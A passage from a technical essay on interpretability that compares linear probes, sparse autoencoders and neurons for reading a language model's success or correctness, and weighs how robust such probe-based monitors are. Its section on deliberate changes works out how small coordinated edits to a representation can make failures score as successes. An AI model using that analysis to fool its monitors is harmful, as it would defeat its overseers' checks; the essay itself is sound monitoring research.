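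Linear probes trained on the labels tracked the concepts better than any of the sparse autoencoders until the correlation between two concepts in the training data reached about 0.9. For a concept that researchers can already label, a direction spread over all the coordinates detected it better than the best single latent. Success and failure can also be labelled, so a sparse autoencoder is most useful for suggesting what an outcome direction might consist of.

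Latents that responded to one concept still affected others when Mueller and colleagues steered them. For each concept, they raised the most strongly correlated latent and used probes on the final layer to measure the change in every concept. They then divided the intended change by the sum of the changes in the other concepts. The average ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84, so the side effects added up to more than the intended effect. The sum covers seven to nine other concepts, such as "past tense" or "science", so a typical side effect was roughly half the size of the intended change at a ratio of 0.25 and about 15% of its size at 0.84.

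Steering two latents at once changed a concept by almost exactly the sum of the separate changes, so the side effects came from individual latents rather than from interactions between them. However, the main experiment set each latent to five times its highest normal value, and some of the side effects could come from pushing the model so far outside its usual range. Repeating the selectivity measurement at normal values would show how many do.

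There is little evidence on how sparse autoencoders represent correctness. Cho and colleagues correlated each of 24,576 latents with correctness on TruthfulQA, and 307 of the correlations were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The strongest was 0.238, so each latent explained less than 6% of the variance, while linear probes explained more than 35%. They conclude that the information is distributed over many latents.

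That comparison exaggerates the gap. The latents came from layer 6 of GPT-2, where the reported AUC is 0.704, but GPT-2's best layer for correctness is layer 11. Under the equal-spread formula, an AUC of 0.704 corresponds to about 13% of the variance. The 35% figure would require an AUC of 0.85, which is more than GPT-2 reaches at any layer, so it probably comes from another model or from training data. If 13% is the right comparison, the best latent alone had over 40% of the readable information. The conversion is rough, but it makes the case for a widely distributed encoding much weaker.

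The latents associated with incorrect answers appeared to respond to hedging, markers of uncertainty and abstract concepts, and those associated with correct answers to named entities, numbers and specific facts. These properties describe how an answer is worded, so each latent would need steps 2 and 3 before anyone called it a correctness feature.

### The case for neurons

Researchers built sparse autoencoders partly because they believed that a network's own neurons were too entangled to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, argue that earlier comparisons tested the coordinates of a layer's output when they should have tested the activations of its neurons, which have a privileged basis. The layer multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's output weights, one for each coordinate of the hidden state, and sums the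 results over all its neurons. A single active neuron can therefore change every coordinate of the output, so information held in one neuron looks distributed there.

Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The athletes that the managers like", for example, the model should prefer "do" to "does". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on this preference and kept the top k as a circuit. They then set everything outside the circuit to its average value and calculated

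faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is the model's preference for the right verb, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with the full model. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with nothing intact and 3.8 with the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.95. They also removed the circuit and kept everything else, to check that the preference disappeared. This second test would expose a representation like D, where copies outside the chosen set can do the same job.

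Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of output coordinates. With a better method for estimating effects, a circuit of about 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on both tests and was as small as the circuit found with sparse autoencoders. The number of distinct neurons may be lower, because a neuron that appears at two positions in the text counts as two. Using neurons also avoids training a second network and introducing its reconstruction errors.

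A further experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" For the Dallas question, the method found 257 important neurons. Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the six groups changed the model's top answer as expected. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

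The name of one neuron in the "say a capital" group is better supported than most. According to its automatic description, it responds to "is" in statements about state capitals. Scaling its activation between zero and twice its normal value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. This test applies step 4 to many cases, but all of them ask for a state capital. Testing prompts about national capitals or a state's largest city would show how narrow the name should be.

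These results are good evidence that any comparison with sparse autoencoders should include neurons. Whole circuits are still hard to read, though. The 23 neurons in the Dallas explanation are 9% of those the method found, and Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Also, the model's next word has to reflect verb agreement and state capitals, whereas nothing requires it to reflect the model's chance of success.

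The neuron basis could still help to explain an outcome direction. The hidden state is a running sum of what earlier layers have added, so a linear probe's score is also a sum. Each neuron contributes its activation times the dot product of its output weights and the probe's weights. A researcher could compare these contributions between successes and failures. If a few neurons accounted for most of the difference, the outcome information would be concentrated in those neurons, even though it is spread across the coordinates of the hidden state.

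## What the spread implies for robustness

Distributed encodings only partly deserve their reputation for robustness, which they have because no single coordinate is essential. An encoding can survive one of the following and fail under another: a fault that wipes out coordinates, a deliberate change to the representation, or the use of a probe on questions unlike its training data.

### Losing coordinates

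Suppose a fault deletes a random half of a representation's 100 coordinates, and a researcher fits a new probe to the rest. In A, the AUC has an even chance of staying at 0.921 or falling to 0.5, depending on whether the informative coordinate survives. In B, the AUC always falls to 0.841.

A and B both have a squared d′ of 4 before the fault and lose 2 on average. A keeps either all 4 or nothing, while B always keeps 2, so spreading the information makes the loss predictable without reducing its average. Which one is better for a monitor after the fault depends on the AUC it requires, because B always reaches 0.8 but never 0.9, while A reaches both half the time.

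C goes only from 0.666 to 0.660, because shared noise had already made most of its coordinates superfluous. It is hard to damage mainly because it never held much. D, with its clean coordinate and 99 noisy copies, is the only one of the four that both predicts well and is hard to damage:

| | Intact | Random half lost | Best coordinate lost | Noise added to every coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
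| A | 0.921 | 0.921 or 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.841 |
| B | 0.921 | 0.841 | 0.920 | 0.841 |
| C | 0.666 | 0.660 | 0.666 | 0.659 |
| D | 0.921 | 0.921 or 0.904 | 0.912 | 0.912 |

The noise added in the last column is independent, with a standard deviation of 1. It degrades A and B equally because B is a rotated copy of A, and rotation doesn't change this kind of noise. In D, a probe can average out the added noise across the copies. Redundancy therefore protects the information, while spread without redundancy only makes the loss gradual.

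All these figures assume a refitted probe. The best probe on the intact version of D puts all its weight on the clean coordinate, because the copies add nothing to it. If that coordinate disappears and the weights stay the same, the AUC falls to 0.5, even though the copies still hold nearly all the information. Likewise, a later layer of the network benefits from redundancy only if its weights already draw on the copies. A penalty on squared weights helps a little, since it moves some of the probe's weight onto the copies.

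The diffused redundancy of image networks suggests that many real layers resemble D more than B. But Nanda and colleagues warn that keeping only some of the neurons can make accuracy more unequal between classes. Average accuracy could therefore fall only slightly while accuracy on a particular class falls a lot.

### Deliberate changes

Making a typical failure look like a typical success means moving its representation from one class average to the other, a straight-line distance of 2 in both A and B. This takes a change of 2 in one coordinate in A, but only 0.2 in each of 100 coordinates in B. Which representation is easier to tamper with depends on what limits the change.

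If we scale the probe's weights to length 1, its score has a standard deviation of 1 within each class in both representations. A limit of ε on each coordinate then lets someone move the score by up to

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The absolute weights add up to 1 in A and to 10 in B. Other limits give different rankings:

| Limit on the change | Largest effect on A's score | Largest effect on B's score |
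|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 in each coordinate | 0.1 | 1 |
| Total length of at most 1 | 1 | 1 |
| At most 1, in a single coordinate | 1 | 0.1 |

Suppose someone changes each coordinate by at most 0.1 to lower the score of every success as far as possible. The AUC falls from 0.921 to 0.910 in A and to 0.760 in B. If the changes had random signs instead, the AUC would stay at 0.921 in both, because the changes would mostly cancel in B. A distributed encoding can thus tolerate small random errors in every coordinate and still be easy to manipulate with small coordinated changes.

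It isn't obvious which limit suits a language model. When someone rewrites a prompt, the earlier layers determine how the representation can change. The person doesn't choose which coordinates change, and one reworded sentence might change all of them by a lot.

A more accurate probe can be easier to attack. In the suppressor pair, a probe on h₁ alone has an AUC of 0.760, and an attacker must change the representation by a length of 1 to shift the probe's score by the gap between the class averages. The best probe, h₁ − 0.8h₂, has an AUC of 0.881, but the same shift takes a change of length only 1/√1.64 = 0.78, because the attacker can also change the noise-cancelling coordinate, h₂.

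Some evidence links redundancy to resistance against manipulated inputs. Nanda and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet50 with one trained to withstand small deliberate changes to its input images. The second network came close to its full accuracy with a smaller share of randomly chosen neurons. Redundancy was generally higher when training limited the total length of the change than when it limited the change to each pixel, although the two limits may not have been equally strict. This kind of training also alters much else about a network, so the comparison doesn't show that redundancy causes the resistance.

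### Moving a probe to new data

The most common practical worry is that a probe will stop working on a different kind of question. Suppose the new data's best possible probe has a separation of d′_best. A probe brought in from elsewhere then has

d′_new = ρ · d′_best

where ρ is the correlation, among cases with the same outcome, between the two probes' scores on the new data. (With w = Σ⁻¹δ for the best probe, the covariance of the two scores is exactly the imported probe's shift between classes.) The number of coordinates doesn't appear in the formula. Spread matters only if it affects ρ.

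Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about misconceptions, and tested them on science questions, commonsense questions and factual claims. The table gives average AUCs over those three test sets. The last column averages the paper's separate results for probes trained and tested on the same kind of data.

| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained jointly on other datasets | Trained on the same dataset |
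|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 family (three sizes) | 0.50–0.51 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.68–0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

Joint training raised the AUC on the held-out dataset in all five instruction-tuned models, and by more than in the GPT-2 family. For Qwen2-7B, the AUCs correspond to a rise in ρ from roughly 0.27 to 0.87. A single weighted sum can thus come close to the best readable performance on a dataset it wasn't trained on, so the TruthfulQA probe's failure doesn't mean that each dataset needs its own direction.

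Some of the gains are less certain than they look. The transfer scores for Mistral-7B had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between random seeds, so its 0.39 may not be reliably below chance. For Qwen2-1.5B, a more detailed table in the same paper implies a TruthfulQA average of 0.65, not 0.53, which would shrink the gain from 32 points to 20. Joint training added variety, but it could also make the training data more similar to the test set. When the test set was science questions, the training data could include commonsense questions, which resemble them more than misconceptions do. Training probes on commonsense questions alone would show how much of the gain came from that resemblance.

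The averages leave out HaluEval, which is an odder case. Cho and colleagues report that the cosine similarity between its correctness direction and TruthfulQA's is only 0.08 in absolute value. If the noise were equal and independent in every coordinate, ρ would equal the cosine. HaluEval's own probe has a d′ of about 3.3, so the TruthfulQA probe's d′ on HaluEval would be at most 0.26 in magnitude, and its AUC would be between 0.43 and 0.57. But AUCs on HaluEval were as low as 0.18, which implies a ρ of about −0.4.

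Correlated noise can produce that gap. In the suppressor pair, the axes of h₁ and h₂ are at right angles, but their values correlate at 0.8 within each class. A low cosine between two directions is therefore weak evidence that they measure different things. Comparing the two probes' scores on the same cases would be more informative than comparing their weights.

Probes transferred even less well between models. A GPT-2 probe had an AUC of 0.59 on GPT-2-Medium, compared with 0.68 for a probe trained on GPT-2-Medium itself under the same procedure. The reverse transfer was at chance, and transfer between GPT-2 and Qwen2-7B gave 0.44 to 0.48. Separately trained networks need not share a coordinate system, so poor transfer between them is unsurprising and is not evidence against either kind of encoding.

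### The same coordinates but a different reading

The value neurons that Xu and colleagues selected appear more stable than these directions. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, the overlap between datasets was above chance in all three layers tested, and it often increased sharply as the selection narrowed to the top-ranked coordinates.

Among the 7-billion-parameter base model and its two reinforcement-learning versions, SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero, the overlap was above chance at every selection size. These are the shares of selected coordinates that two models had in common, converted from the paper's overlap measure:

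| Coordinates selected | Base and SimpleRL-Zoo | Base and PPO-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo and PPO-Zero | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 84% | 83% | 81% | 50% |
| Top 10% | 60% | 58% | 53% | 10% |
| Top 1% | 44% | 45% | 38% | 1% |

More than half of the top 1% of coordinates still changed from one model to another. It's unclear how much of that change came from the extra training, because the comparison lacks a baseline of two selections from the same model using different sampled answers. A coordinate could also appear in every selection because of its scale, whether or not it predicts success.

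A probe can fail on a new dataset even if the top-ranked coordinates overlap perfectly. The ranking sums absolute weights, so it ignores whether a high value indicates success or failure. Suppose A's informative coordinate is 2 higher for successes on one dataset and 2 lower on another. The ranking would select the same coordinate on both, but a probe trained on one would have an AUC of 0.079 on the other. In B, reversing the difference between successes and failures in half of the 100 coordinates would lower a transferred probe's AUC to 0.5, although all 100 would remain equally informative.

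The reading can also drift without any change in AUC. Suppose every case in the new dataset is 1 higher on A's informative coordinate, perhaps because the questions are longer. Successes would still rank above failures as often as before, but a monitor using the old threshold would misclassify half of the failures. With equal numbers of successes and failures, its accuracy would fall from 84% to 74%.

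Conversely, predictions can be stable even when the selected coordinates change. Two researchers could select completely different sets of copies from D and both predict the outcome well. Overlap between the selected coordinates is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for transfer, so it's better to test the trained probe directly.

Xu and colleagues did this once, with Llama-3.1-8B. A value probe trained on MATH500 had an AUC of 0.692 on GSM8K, close to the 0.69 reported for the same model on MATH500. Question length alone had an AUC of 0.661 on GSM8K. If the test covered all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and the model failed about 9% of them, each AUC has a standard error of nearly 0.03, so the probe's advantage over length could easily be noise. Both datasets are also mathematical, so this transfer is easier than those in the TruthfulQA experiments.

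### Whether larger probes transfer better

Whether a probe is more robust when the outcome information is spread over many coordinates depends on how the data change. Suppose that on new data every coordinate has an independent 20% chance of reversing its relation to the outcome. In A, the AUC would be 0.921 four times out of five and 0.079 otherwise. In B, about 20 of the 100 coordinates would reverse and cancel 20 others, which leaves a d′ of 1.2 and an AUC of about 0.80. A probe on many coordinates is safer here because independent reversals are unlikely to affect most of them at once. If a single cause reversed all the coordinates together, B would be as risky as A.

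Using more coordinates also gives a probe more chances to pick up cues that hold only in the training data. Suppose one coordinate has a reliable shift of 2, and another tracks some feature of the wording and has a shift of 1 that reverses on the new data. A probe on the reliable coordinate alone has an AUC of 0.921 on both datasets, while the AUC of a probe on both coordinates falls from 0.943 on the training data to 0.829 on the new data. But if the wording coordinate had the larger shift in training, say 2.2, a one-coordinate probe would use that coordinate and have an AUC of 0.06 on the new data, compared with 0.42 for the two-coordinate probe.

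The clearest recent result in favour of smaller probes comes from Cho and colleagues, who trained on TruthfulQA with Qwen2-7B and compared a probe on five fitted directions with a probe on all 3,584 coordinates:

| Test set | Five directions | Full representation |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| Commonsense questions | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Factual claims | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The gaps of 0.10 to 0.14 are larger than the discrepancies of up to 0.07 between the paper's reports of the five-direction scores. They suggest that the full probe had fitted something peculiar to TruthfulQA. They aren't evidence in favour of concentrated encodings, though, because each of the five directions is a weighted sum of all 3,584 coordinates, so both probes use the whole representation. The smaller probe's weights were more constrained, and the full probe might have done as well with a stronger penalty.

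Xu and colleagues' GSM8K test has a similar problem. The value probe scored 0.692, higher than the 0.641 scored by a difference-in-averages probe on the full hidden state. But the paper doesn't report the pruning level for that test or the data used to train the full-state probe, so we can't tell whether the value probe did better because it used fewer coordinates.

A direction that uses every coordinate can still transfer well. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained one on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to five other datasets. The ranges cover six models, and the baseline is a classifier trained on embeddings of the same trivia questions.

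| Test set | Direction from trivia | Embedding baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| Olympic medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| GSM8K word problems | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

The trivia direction worked on arithmetic questions such as "What is 5 plus 2?" and failed only on word problems that take several steps, which complicates the paper's suggestion that factual and arithmetic correctness have separate directions. More training data didn't help with the word problems, so a badly estimated direction doesn't explain the failure.

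Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that directions trained on the smaller datasets transferred less consistently, and that most were nearly at right angles to one another. These directions also used every coordinate, so spread can't explain either result. The researchers suggest that a varied dataset is less likely to contain patterns a probe can exploit. This fits the gains from joint training and is a better-supported explanation of good transfer than the number of coordinates.

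There is little evidence on more flexible ways of reading a representation. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple probes generalised better to new kinds of data than sparse autoencoders did, which is weak evidence against relying on a few learned features.

None of these experiments changes only the number of coordinates. A researcher could do that by selecting coordinates and fitting probes on one dataset, then drawing best-k and random-k curves for both that dataset and a new one. If extra coordinates mostly carry cues specific to the training data, the curve on the new dataset should peak early and then fall while the curve on the original keeps rising. If they mostly average out independent changes, both curves should rise together.
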